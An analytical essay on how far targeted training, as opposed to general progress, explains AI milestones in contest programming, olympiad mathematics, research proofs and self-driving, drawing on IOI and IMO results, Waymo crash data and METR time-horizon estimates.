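The gold threshold was 438.3 points. Fine-tuning more than doubled the small model's score, but reinforcement learning added only 11 points. Without fine-tuning, reinforcement learning did little better, raising the score from 130 to about 149. One limit is that the method needs problems that a model solves only some of the time. Ficek and colleagues also point to the length of the solutions, since a single reward at the end carries little information about which steps were useful.

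The large model gained much less from fine-tuning, rising from 45.5% to 50.7% of the available points. GLM-5.2, another developer's model that had not gone through NVIDIA's pipeline, scored 66.0% on a single attempt. Using a better general model therefore raised the score more than giving NVIDIA's large model this contest training. GLM-5.2's developers may have trained it on contest problems too, so its score doesn't measure the effect of general training alone.

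Strong models may gain less from targeting because of the choice of teacher, rather than because they have less room to improve. For the IOI 2026 system, Ficek and colleagues fine-tuned the large model on solutions by GLM-5.2 instead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and its score rose to 59.4%. The table compares each model's gain with the gap between it and its teacher.

| Model and teacher | Before | Teacher | After fine-tuning | Share of gap closed |
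|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21.7% | 55.3% | 46.7% | 74% |
| Large model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.5% | 55.3% | 50.7% | 53% |
| Large model, GLM-5.2 | 45.5% | 66.0% | 59.4% | 68% |

In each case, fine-tuning closed between half and three-quarters of the gap. The small model had the most to gain because it started furthest behind its teacher. This suggests that much of the benefit of contest training came from quickly copying ability that another developer's model already had. However, there are only three cases, and the models received different amounts of training. The pattern is also less clear on LiveCodeBench Pro, another set of contest problems, where both NVIDIA models ended slightly above DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

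### The IOI 2026 run

Ficek and colleagues ran their system during IOI 2026, before the problems became public, under the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27 and the gold threshold was 361.12. The team believes its system is the first AI to outscore the top human on any IOI problem set. The organisers did not supervise the run or include it in the official rankings, so the result is known only from NVIDIA's account.

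The system used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 processors at once, so it and the human contestants did not have equal resources. NVIDIA stored the model's numbers at lower precision, which made it write programs 3.7 times as fast but cut its score for a single attempt at IOI 2025 from 59.4% to 52.8%. Trading accuracy for more attempts makes sense only if selection and feedback can turn the extra attempts into points.

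NVIDIA also expanded the last round from 200 programs per problem to 1,000 and added a more elaborate ranking method similar to o1-ioi's. These changes had no clear effect. Five later runs with the standard version of GenCorrect averaged 521.72 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, and the live score was within that range. At least one of the five runs fell below the top human score.

The published results for IOI 2026 compare only the specialised model with the human scores, so they don't show whether contest training was necessary. To find out, NVIDIA would need to give GLM-5.2, or its own large model before fine-tuning, the same 50 submissions and feedback.

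### The numbers in the toy model

To fit GenCorrect, the toy model needs another term, T, for what test-time compute adds. The condition for reaching a milestone becomes

G + S + T ≥ D

In IOI 2025 points, D is 438.3 for gold. For the small model, G is 130, S is 161 from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together, and T is 177, for a total of 468, which is enough for gold. Without the targeted training that S measures, the total would be 307, well short of gold. Before contest training, the model would have scored only 272 even with credit for the best of 200 attempts at every subtask.

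For the large model, G is 273, S is 31 and T is 198, for a total of 502. Without S, the total would be 471, still above the gold threshold, so the model would probably have reached gold without contest training if GenCorrect had helped it as much. GenCorrect might have helped less, because the fine-tuning data included examples of improving an earlier solution, which is what the model does in GenCorrect. So some of the 198 points counted under T may belong under S.

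The figures also show that the toy model is too simple in treating general capability and test-time compute as separate. The large model used feedback better than the small one. After the first round of GenCorrect, the large model was 17 points behind, and after the fifth it was 34 points ahead.

OpenAI's ratings allow a rough estimate of the time targeting can save. Contest-specific training and selection raised o1's rating by 541 points, and o3 was rated 1,051 points above o1. If ratings rose steadily between the two models, OpenAI would have passed o1-ioi's rating about halfway from o1 to o3 without the specialised system. OpenAI published o3's results within six months of IOI 2024, so the specialised work saved a few months. AlphaCode 2's lead of about a year is the longest in these cases. Like AlphaGo's lead, these leads could change the order only of milestones that were close together,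 so they can't explain why contest medals came years before reliable household robots.

However, this calculation covers only the contest-specific work that developers added to general models, not the programming problems already in those models' training. If no developer had used such problems for reinforcement learning, medals might have come much later. Nobody has published a comparison with a model as capable as o3 that lacked this training, so the full effect of targeting could be considerably larger than a year.

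### Did contest skill carry over to practical software work?

A contest problem is short, states exactly what is wanted, and needs one new program. Practical software work usually means changing a large existing project based on an incomplete description of what is wrong. SWE-bench Verified tests part of this with 500 real issues from software projects and checks each fix with automated tests.

OpenAI's reasoning models improved at practical software work as well as contests. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 8.1 points, o1 beat o1-preview by 8.6, and o3 beat o1 by 22.8. On 65 larger projects from HackerRank, o1 succeeded on its first attempt 63.92% of the time, about 3 points higher than o1-preview. OpenAI takes these gains as evidence that better reasoning helps with both kinds of work. But it gave no software-engineering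 results for o1-ioi, the one model in the series that differed from its predecessor mainly by extra contest training. The gains could have come from general reasoning, contest practice or training on software tasks.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), an earlier NVIDIA project, offers a cleaner comparison because its researchers trained models on one kind of task at a time and tested them after each stage. The table gives the range of changes, in percentage points, across two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model and one 14-billion-parameter model. LiveCodeBench v6 consists of contest-style problems.

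| Reinforcement-learning stage, in order | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | +9.2 to +10.6 | +2.1 to +4.3 |
| Following exact instructions | −1.4 to +0.4 | −0.9 to +0.1 |
| Mathematics problems | −0.3 to +2.2 | +0.1 to +2.3 |
| Contest programming | +2.4 to +4.1 | −0.1 to +1.0 |
| Repairing software | −0.4 to +0.4 | +3.5 to +5.6 |

Training on either contests or software repair improved performance on that task and did almost nothing for the other. Both benchmarks use automated tests, so this can't be because only one skill is checkable. The reward for software repair was also fairly crude. It measured how closely the model's fix resembled the human-written one, without running the repaired program during training.

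The largest improvement on contest problems came from the first stage, even though the researchers had removed mathematics and contest problems from it. That stage trained the model to produce answers that people prefer and made its reasoning shorter and less repetitive, so more solutions fit within the length limit. Here, general training raised the contest score more than targeted training did. The order of the stages may exaggerate the difference, since the first stage had the easiest improvements left to make. The models had also imitated many solutions to contest and software tasks before any of these stages, which may have left less room for transfer between them.

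A later model in the series shows how much performance on the two skills can differ. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared their model with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is about the same size.

| Test | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| IOI 2025, points out of 600 | 439 | 349 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 87.2% | 74.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50.2% | 69.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 21.1% | 40.5% |

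Unlike Qwen, Nemotron-Cascade 2 reached gold at the IOI, but it resolved far fewer real software issues. Their developers' choices evidently affected which skill each model acquired first, since two models of similar size should be strong and weak at the same tasks if difficulty alone set the order. Yang and colleagues think Nemotron-Cascade 2 needs stronger pretraining in factual knowledge and more reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. They had trained it on some software tasks, so a complete lack of training doesn't explain its weakness there.

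This makes a contest medal hard to interpret as a sign of practical skill. Better contest results came with much better results on real software issues for o3, but not for Nemotron-Cascade 2. To tell which case applies to a new model, a customer would need to know how much of its training was on contests, which developers rarely publish.

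## Olympiad mathematics: from specialised provers to general models

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives contestants two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. Full marks require a complete proof, which a test suite can't mark the way it marks contest programs. In 2024, Google DeepMind avoided this problem with systems that wrote proofs in formal languages. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level with language models that wrote proofs in ordinary prose. In contest programming, too, specialised systems came first and general models soon after. For both contests, it is unclear whether AI would have succeeded so early if nobody had aimed at them.

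### How a proof checker supplied the reward

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for algebra, number theory and combinatorics, writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker verifies each step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) treats proving a theorem as a one-player game. The position is a list of what the player may assume and what remains to be proved. A move is a short command, called a tactic, that might simplify an equation or split a goal into two. Lean either rejects the tactic or carries it out and returns the new position. The game ends when nothing is left to prove or the system reaches its computing limit.

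Each tactic costs one point, so AlphaProof learns to prefer short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, the score depends only on the longest part:

R = −max(n_1, n_2, …)

where n_1, n_2 and so on are the numbers of steps in each part. Parts of three and seven steps score −7, while two parts of five steps score −5, although both proofs take ten steps. The rule encourages AlphaProof to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

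In AlphaProof, a neural network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a search procedure explores the most promising lines. Google DeepMind took this design from AlphaZero, its program for chess, Go and shogi. AlphaZero could practise by playing against itself, but a theorem prover needs statements to prove, and people had written few in Lean. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand, and the team trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate more. This model turned about 1 million problems into 80 million formal ones. Even wrong translations were useful, because they were still definite statements that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove.

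Translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI processor), and reinforcement learning took another 80,000. A single processor would have needed almost 500 years for both. Hubert and colleagues call this "domain-specific training" and think few academic groups could afford it.

On the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training after it receives the question. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof trains on them. Unlike ordinary test-time compute, this changes the network's parameters. Hubert and colleagues tested the system on 258 past olympiad problems, none of them in geometry.

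| Method | Average computation per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% |
| Practice on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% |
| Practice on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% |

Using 360,000 times as much computation added 25 percentage points, less than AlphaProof achieved in the first two TPU-minutes.

Lean's library lacked many concepts used in olympiad geometry, so Google DeepMind used a second system, AlphaGeometry 2, for those problems. It pairs a language model with a program that deduces everything that follows from a diagram. If the program can't reach the required conclusion, the language model suggests an extra point or line, and the program tries again.

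### The silver-level result of 2024

Google DeepMind (2024) announced that the two systems had solved four of that year's six problems, scoring 28 points, one below the gold threshold. Experts had translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Some of these asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini produced 500 guesses for each, and AlphaProof tried to rule out the wrong ones by disproving them. It eliminated 99% of them on one problem but only 7% on another.

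AlphaProof then solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, taking two to three days on each. One was the year's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician, and Joseph Myers graded the proofs under the official rules and gave them full marks. But AlphaProof had far more time than the contestants and did not have to read the problems in ordinary language.

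AlphaProof solved neither combinatorics problem at the 2024 olympiad. Combinatorics was also its weakest subject on past olympiads, where even with the most computation it solved 20.3% of the problems, against 72.6% in algebra and 75.7% in number theory. Part of the reason may be that combinatorics problems are harder to translate into Lean, since unreliable translation makes practice with a proof checker less useful. The Gemini translator succeeded on 81.3% of a sample of algebra problems but only 33.3% of the combinatorics ones, and experts failed to translate one of the 2024 combinatorics problems on the first day.

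Targeted training produced this milestone. Before AlphaProof, the most advanced systems could typically solve only a few of the easiest olympiad problems. On miniF2F, a set of school-level contest problems, the best score before the 2024 olympiad was 43.4%. AlphaProof scored 96.3% on a corrected version, using two TPU-minutes per problem. No general language model of the time was close to a silver medal.

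### Two descriptions of the 2025 gold

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved the first five problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad perfectly and missed the sixth. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) notes that their scores of 35 exactly met the gold threshold. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that only 67 of the 630 human contestants won gold. Both models worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit.

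OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company's system was not "an IMO-specific model", in a thread that Willison quotes. He contrasted it with earlier AI systems for Go and poker, which took researchers years to build and could do little besides play those games. Brown said in Sequoia Capital's interview with the team, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, that he had worked on such systems and did not want to build another. The team avoided Lean for the same reason. It relied on reinforcement learning for tasks that are hard to check, on much longer reasoning and on many lines of reasoning in parallel. It planned to use all of these techniques in other products.

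The same interview describes a deliberate push for the olympiad. Three researchers formed the core team, which depended on colleagues who worked on pretraining and infrastructure. The final sprint lasted about two months, and the ideas had started coming together perhaps six months earlier.

Google was more specific about what it had added for the contest. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google gave this version of Gemini extra reinforcement learning that could use more theorem-proving and problem-solving data. Google also gave it access to a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added general hints about olympiad problems to its instructions. The acknowledgements thank 50 experts for data and evaluations.

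A system can apply general-purpose techniques to a specific target, so Brown's claim would be true even if the model had practised on many olympiad proofs. The same goes for OpenAI's similar statement about the ICPC programming finals. The sprint counts as targeted effort, since three researchers spent their time preparing for one contest. Google's additions were targeted too, but they improved a model that general training had already made capable.

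The scores of publicly available models give a rough idea of how much the extra work helped. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on newly released contests, found that these models scored below 40% on the 2025 olympiad, or fewer than 17 points. Google's and OpenAI's systems therefore scored at least 18 points more. Targeted training accounts for only part of this gap, which also includes the effects of extra computation and of any general improvements the companies had not yet released.

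Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that Google mostly drew out ability that existing models already had. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model MathArena tested, solved one moderately hard problem when it could submit the best of four attempts. Months earlier, OpenAI's small o3-mini model had seemed to have much of what it needed for proofs it couldn't yet complete. If this is right, developers needed only modest effort because general progress had brought the olympiad within reach.

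Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's team, said that they went ahead because a gold medal felt possible with a couple of months' effort. Their quick success is therefore weak evidence that the focused effort brought the milestone forward by much.

Combinatorics seems to have been harder for both AlphaProof and the language models that followed it. OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem in 2025, a hard combinatorics problem, despite a large amount of computation. Alexander Wei suggested that such problems need leaps of insight, while models are better at taking many small steps. Difficulties with Lean can't fully explain this weakness, since the language models shared it.

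### What outsiders could check

The olympiad's coordinators graded Google's solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions, but did not examine the model or how Google had used it. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reports that the organisers could not confirm how much computing power the companies used or whether people had helped.

OpenAI did not enter the olympiad but ran its model on the problems after their release. It hired former olympiad medallists to grade the proofs, and three graders had to agree on each one. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad* notes that the olympiad could not verify the score. OpenAI had exactly enough points for gold, so losing one point would have reduced the result to silver. But OpenAI published the proofs, so other mathematicians could grade them.

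The training is much harder to check. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* lists questions from the AI critic Gary Marcus about the training data, the cost per problem and how well the results would transfer to other sciences. OpenAI had answered none of them. To measure the effect of targeted training, outsiders would also need to know how many olympiad-style proofs the model had practised on and how an otherwise identical model performed without that practice.

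Outsiders can test OpenAI's claim that its techniques were general. If they were, the company's later products should do well at the olympiad without a special team to prepare them.

### Full marks in 2026

Several systems reportedly scored 42 out of 42 on the 2026 problems, but the results came from separate tests with different graders.

| System | Score | Who ran it | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
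| Huawei's Celia | 42 | Huawei | Olympiad organisers |
| Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | Xiaohongshu | Olympiad organisers |
| One system each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 each | Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures | AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude |

According to The Straits Times, Xiaohongshu said that companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished, had to answer by a deadline and could not intervene while their systems worked. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that only the two Chinese entries were officially graded, which much of the press missed. Das's test is weaker evidence because language models can accept flawed proofs, and here agents based on Claude marked the work of another Anthropic model.

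According to DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026), Xiaohongshu's developers built special software around a branch of their model. The software repeatedly generated proofs and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The official results therefore don't show that an ordinary model can get full marks unaided. Customers who download the published model get neither the branch nor the software.

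*DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), by Cline, a maker of AI coding tools, is more informative about general models because it tested several that were already on sale. Graders did not know which model had written each answer. The gold threshold was 29 points.

| Model | Best score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | $5.13 |
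| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | $0.12 |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | $2.39 |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 42 in Das's test but 35 here, a seven-point difference due to either the run or the grader. Even with that much uncertainty, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored well above the threshold. This supports OpenAI's claim that olympiad ability would carry over into general products, although the two models may also have been trained on olympiad proofs.

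These scores allow a rough estimate of how much sooner targeted work produced results. If the best publicly available model would have scored 17 points in July 2025 and improved steadily to 42 by July 2026, it would have passed 35 points in less than nine months. This assumes that the two years' problems were equally hard, but it suggests that the specialised work of 2025 brought gold forward by months rather than years. AlphaProof's silver came about a year before general language models did better.

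The table also contains evidence against a single general ability. DeepSeek V4 Flash beat GLM 5.2 by nine points on the mathematics olympiad, but GLM was ahead on single attempts at the 2025 informatics olympiad. This reversal could be due to differences in what their developers trained them on, or to chance, since the mathematics olympiad has only six problems.

### What forecasters expected

Few forecasters expected a gold medal by 2025. In a public exchange in late 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance at 8%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expected more abrupt progress than Christiano, put it at 16% or more. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of only about two, and both men had thought gold unlikely.

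Shortly before the contest, many people still doubted that AI would win gold. According to The Decoder, prediction markets put the chance of AI winning gold before the end of 2025 below 20%, under slightly stricter criteria than OpenAI's test. About two months before the contest, an OpenAI researcher told Brown that he would gladly bet against the company's model at two-to-one odds. A writer at Epoch AI was more confident about a specialised system, giving AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold.

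A forecast of this kind combines a guess about difficulty with a guess about effort. By 2025, the guess about effort was unlikely to be the main source of error, because anyone following the subject knew that companies wanted an olympiad gold medal. Google had come within a point of gold in 2024, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had included the medal in a presentation to investors in 2021.

The mathematician Terence Tao said in June 2025 that AI could not yet solve olympiad problems in real time, and that companies "can't hire enough humans" to grade the long proofs that training would require. In The Decoder's view, prediction-market traders similarly assumed that a model would need explicit training on olympiad proofs, with expert feedback at every step. If so, the traders overestimated the difficulty for current methods because they thought checking would cost more than it did.

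The 2016 survey of AI researchers supports the same conclusion, because its forecast of around 2050 for the Putnam already assumed that a leading lab would try. Alexander Wei said that OpenAI's 2025 model was even better at Putnam problems than at olympiad ones, because the Putnam allows less time per problem and depends more on knowledge. His comment supports using olympiad results to judge the Putnam forecast.

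Alexander Wei thought the model would do well on the written part of the Physics Olympiad, but he did not expect the same approach to be enough for the experimental part. His colleague Sheryl Hsu said they would need to "solve robotics first".

### From contests to research mathematics

A strong student can solve a contest problem in about an hour and a half. Alexander Wei estimated that a research breakthrough takes closer to 1,500 hours. In July 2025, he called the gap "very intimidating", and Brown described a mathematics professor who sent him the same problem with each new reasoning model. OpenAI's olympiad model still couldn't solve it, although it now answered that it couldn't.

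FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, fills part of this gap. Its hardest section, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems with definite answers that a computer can check. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the section saturated.

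Epoch AI had corrected the benchmark in between, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% would have meant solving only about 9% of the rest.

Most of the improvement came in 2026. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% at the start of the year, and its successor Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on the corrected set (The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75%.

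Developers had good reasons to target FrontierMath, which is famous, easy to mark and partly funded by OpenAI. A company could write similar problems with checkable answers and train on them without seeing the real ones. Neither company has published enough about its training to show whether it did so. The scores show that models moved well beyond school contests, but this progress may have depended on further targeted training.

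Proving new theorems is a harder test because no solutions are known beforehand. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It said the main result on each had not advanced for at least a decade. The solutions came from an internal version of Astra, which OpenAI called its "next major model" (quoted in Willison, 2026), so OpenAI had not built a separate system for research mathematics. OpenAI said each solution cost less than $2,000.

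Willison points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it tried only these ten, the project cost at most $20,000 and every attempt succeeded. If it tried 1,000, the project could have cost $2 million, with a success rate of 1%. The proofs would be equally valid either way, but a 1% success rate would be much weaker evidence that the model can solve a problem a mathematician happens to choose.

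OpenAI also published Lean versions of the work, so outsiders can check the logic without trusting the company. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem OpenAI claims to have proved. AlphaProof's translator correctly translated only 60% of a sample of olympiad problems on its first attempt, so this step can easily go wrong. Mathematicians also have to judge how much a result matters, which can't be checked in Lean.

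If these problems needed about 1,500 hours of human work each, the length of the tasks AI systems could do, measured in human time, grew a thousandfold within about a year of the 2025 olympiad. That is ten doublings, or one every five weeks. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for software tasks up to early 2025, and although progress has since quickened, the difference is large. Human time may be a poor guide to difficulty in mathematics. OpenAI may have reported the problems that happened to suit its model, or developers may have worked especially hard on mathematics. The published results aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

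Some of the effort has also moved from training to use. Willison describes a related project in which Anthropic used its general model Claude Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic spent $100,000 on the model's output and prompted the model to ignore easy finds. A user can target a research problem this way even if the developer never trained the model for it.

Research also involves posing problems. Hubert and colleagues think that moving from contests to research will require AI systems to build theories and develop some sense of which ideas are interesting. Brown likewise said in 2025 that models were good at solving problems but still had difficulty coming up with new ones. People had posed all ten problems in OpenAI's announcement.

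## Driving, robot manipulation and factual accuracy: heavy effort, slower progress

AI systems went from middling results to gold medals at programming and mathematics contests in about three years. Driving has taken much longer, although companies have spent billions of dollars on it. Robots still struggle with housework, and language models still state falsehoods with confidence, even though developers have worked on both problems for years. A lack of effort therefore can't fully explain the slower progress in these areas.

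### Seventeen years of work on driverless cars

Google started a self-driving car project in 2009 that later became the company Waymo. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of American car insurers. IIHS notes that Waymo's cars need no human supervision under certain conditions, but that no car can yet drive itself under all conditions.

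Waymo has raised about $27 billion since it separated from Google's project, according to EVMagz. A single round in February 2026 raised $16 billion of that, according to Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026). The total excludes what Google spent before the separation and what rival companies have spent. It also includes money for expanding the taxi service, which doesn't necessarily improve the driving.

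Alphabet's history is a rough test of the effort view, because its companies worked on driving, board games and mathematics. Google started on driving six years before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, but AlphaGo, built by a team of only 15 to 20 people, won about five years before the public could hail a driverless taxi in Phoenix. That taxi service still opened four years before AlphaProof reached silver-medal level at the mathematics olympiad. Driving took more years of work than mathematics, so a defender of the effort view can fairly attribute its earlier arrival to Google's early start.

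The years of work also overstate how long good methods have been available. Google started working on self-driving cars before deep learning transformed computer vision around 2012, so much of the early effort relied on methods that could not handle the task.

The service has grown quickly since 2024. Paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 less than two years later (Liberal.gr, *Waymo*). By September 2026 Waymo had more than 4,000 taxis in 15 American cities (Clubic, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). The following month it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

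Waymo also publishes a table comparing its crash record over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Miles per crash, Waymo | Miles per crash, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1.5 million | 265,000 |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 3.4 million | 620,000 |
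| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | About 90 million | 4.8 million |

The last row is based on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars were in about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Clubic notes that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to report on fatal crashes separately.

IIHS independently reached a similar result, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report almost any contact to the federal government, while people often report nothing, so IIHS kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 driverless crashes. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, almost the same difference as in Waymo's own data.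 The results varied by city, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object to comparing Waymo with the average human driver, who may be distracted or have an old car. Part of Waymo's advantage could therefore come from automatic emergency braking, which many new cars also have. This is a fair objection to the size of the advantage, but it matters less for the milestone, since most definitions of safe driving refer to the drivers now on the road.

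People still help Waymo's cars remotely. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's remote team assisted cars in California 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in the third quarter of 2026. The rate was unchanged from the previous quarter, although collisions per mile had fallen to their lowest level in seven quarters. Waymo also stopped using freeways for more than two months in the middle of the year. AI has therefore reached the milestone of driving more safely than people on mapped city streets with occasional remote help, but it cannot yet drive anywhere without help.

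Some of the delay comes from difficulty getting permission to operate rather than from driving skill. Infobae reports that officials in several of the largest American cities are still reluctant to let Waymo operate because they worry about traffic disruption and lost jobs. A model doesn't need this kind of permission to attempt last year's contest problems.

### How quickly driving improves compared with software

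The best comparison of rates of progress is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025. METR, the research organisation behind Kwa and colleagues' study of software tasks, wanted to know whether time horizons grow as quickly in other fields. It calculated time horizons from published scores on nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate how long people need for each task, and ran almost no new experiments.

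METR used the equation from the software study with one addition for multiple-choice questions:

p(success) = c + (1 − c) σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

The new term c is the chance of guessing correctly, which is one in four for a question with four options. The model's time horizon h, the human time t and the slope β are as before.

When METR had scores for each task or difficulty level, it could estimate both h and β. For some benchmarks it had only an overall score, which can't determine two unknowns, so it assumed that β was 0.6, the average for its software tasks, and searched for the h that would produce that score.

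That assumption can change the estimated horizon a lot. Suppose half the tasks on a benchmark take people 15 minutes, half take an hour, and nobody can guess the answers. A model that scores 50% has a horizon of 30 minutes whatever β is. A model that scores 65% has a horizon of about 65 minutes if β is 0.6, but about 130 minutes if β is 0.3.

METR needed a different method for driving. Volunteers and tracking apps record how far Tesla's driving system, FSD, travels before its human driver takes over. METR converted these distances into times by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If the system fails at a constant rate, with an average of k minutes between failures, its chance of driving t minutes without a failure is e^(−t/k). This chance falls to one half at t = k ln 2, or about 0.69k minutes, which METR used as the time horizon.

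In software, mathematics contests and science questions, models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and those horizons doubled every two to six months. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled about every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

A skill at a low level may still be improving quickly, so its current level alone doesn't show how soon it will reach a milestone. On tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen or browser, horizons were about 50 times shorter than in other fields but grew at a similar rate. A gap of 50 times is 5.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, a skill that far behind reaches the others' present level in less than two years, which fits METR's remark that computer use was about two years behind. At 20 months per doubling, it takes more than nine years.

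METR says each benchmark's result is noisy and readers should put more weight on the overall pattern. Several benchmarks had no human timings. Thomas Kwa timed himself on a sample from one set of mathematics problems, and for a set of programming problems he relied on how long similar ones had taken him when he prepared for job interviews. Some leaderboards also lacked the best models available at the time.

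The driving figure could understate progress if drivers turn FSD on only where they expect it to work and try it in harder conditions as it improves. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed for the comparison. The 20-month doubling time therefore describes only Tesla's system, not the best that anyone could do with the same effort.

The comparison may also exaggerate the difference between driving and software. Driving was the only one of METR's fields measured outside a benchmark, and METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work because tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. Benchmark builders may also favour fields where they expect progress soon. Some of the gap in growth rates could therefore reflect the difference between benchmarks and practical use, which would also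 appear if someone measured software engineering on the job.

### The effect of a stricter pass mark

A model can make many mistakes in a contest and still do well. The gold threshold at the 2026 informatics olympiad was about 60% of the available points. Contestants could submit 50 programs for each problem, and wrong programs harmed no one because the judge simply discarded them. A model that writes a correct program only 4.5% of the time has a 90% chance of solving a problem in 50 attempts, if the attempts are independent.

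A self-driving car cannot retry after a failure. To match human drivers on serious crashes, it can have only about one every 4.8 million miles, more than five times the 850,000 miles that Waymo assumes an average person drives in a lifetime.

Suppose that a car, left to itself, makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles, that each error leads to a crash, and that errors per mile halve at regular intervals. The number of halvings needed is

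n = log₂(target distance / present distance)

and the waiting time is n multiplied by the halving time. The table uses four months, close to the doubling time that METR reports for software in 2024, and 20 months, the one for Tesla's system. Halving the errors per mile is the same as doubling the distance between them.

| Target | Halvings | Wait at 4 months each | Wait at 20 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
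| One error in 10,000 miles | 3.3 | 1.1 years | 5.5 years |
| One in 265,000 miles (the human rate for crashes with injuries) | 8.1 | 2.7 years | 13.4 years |
| One in 4.8 million miles (the human rate for serious crashes) | 12.2 | 4.1 years | 20.4 years |

At the same rate of improvement, an impressive demonstration can take a year or so and a safe product many more years. A tenfold improvement in the car is only 3.3 of the 12.2 halvings, so it doesn't mean the car will be ready soon.

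Targeted work that halves errors once brings the target forward by one halving time, which is four months in one column and 20 months in the other. If extra effort can achieve the same gain in both cases, it saves more time where progress is slow, so slow progress alone is no reason to think that effort is wasted.

Assuming a constant halving time may be optimistic, because developers find it harder to learn from errors as they become rare. A million miles of testing yields 1,000 errors at the starting rate but usually none at the human rate for serious crashes. Developers can also learn from near misses and simulated crashes, but these may not include the situation that causes the next real crash.

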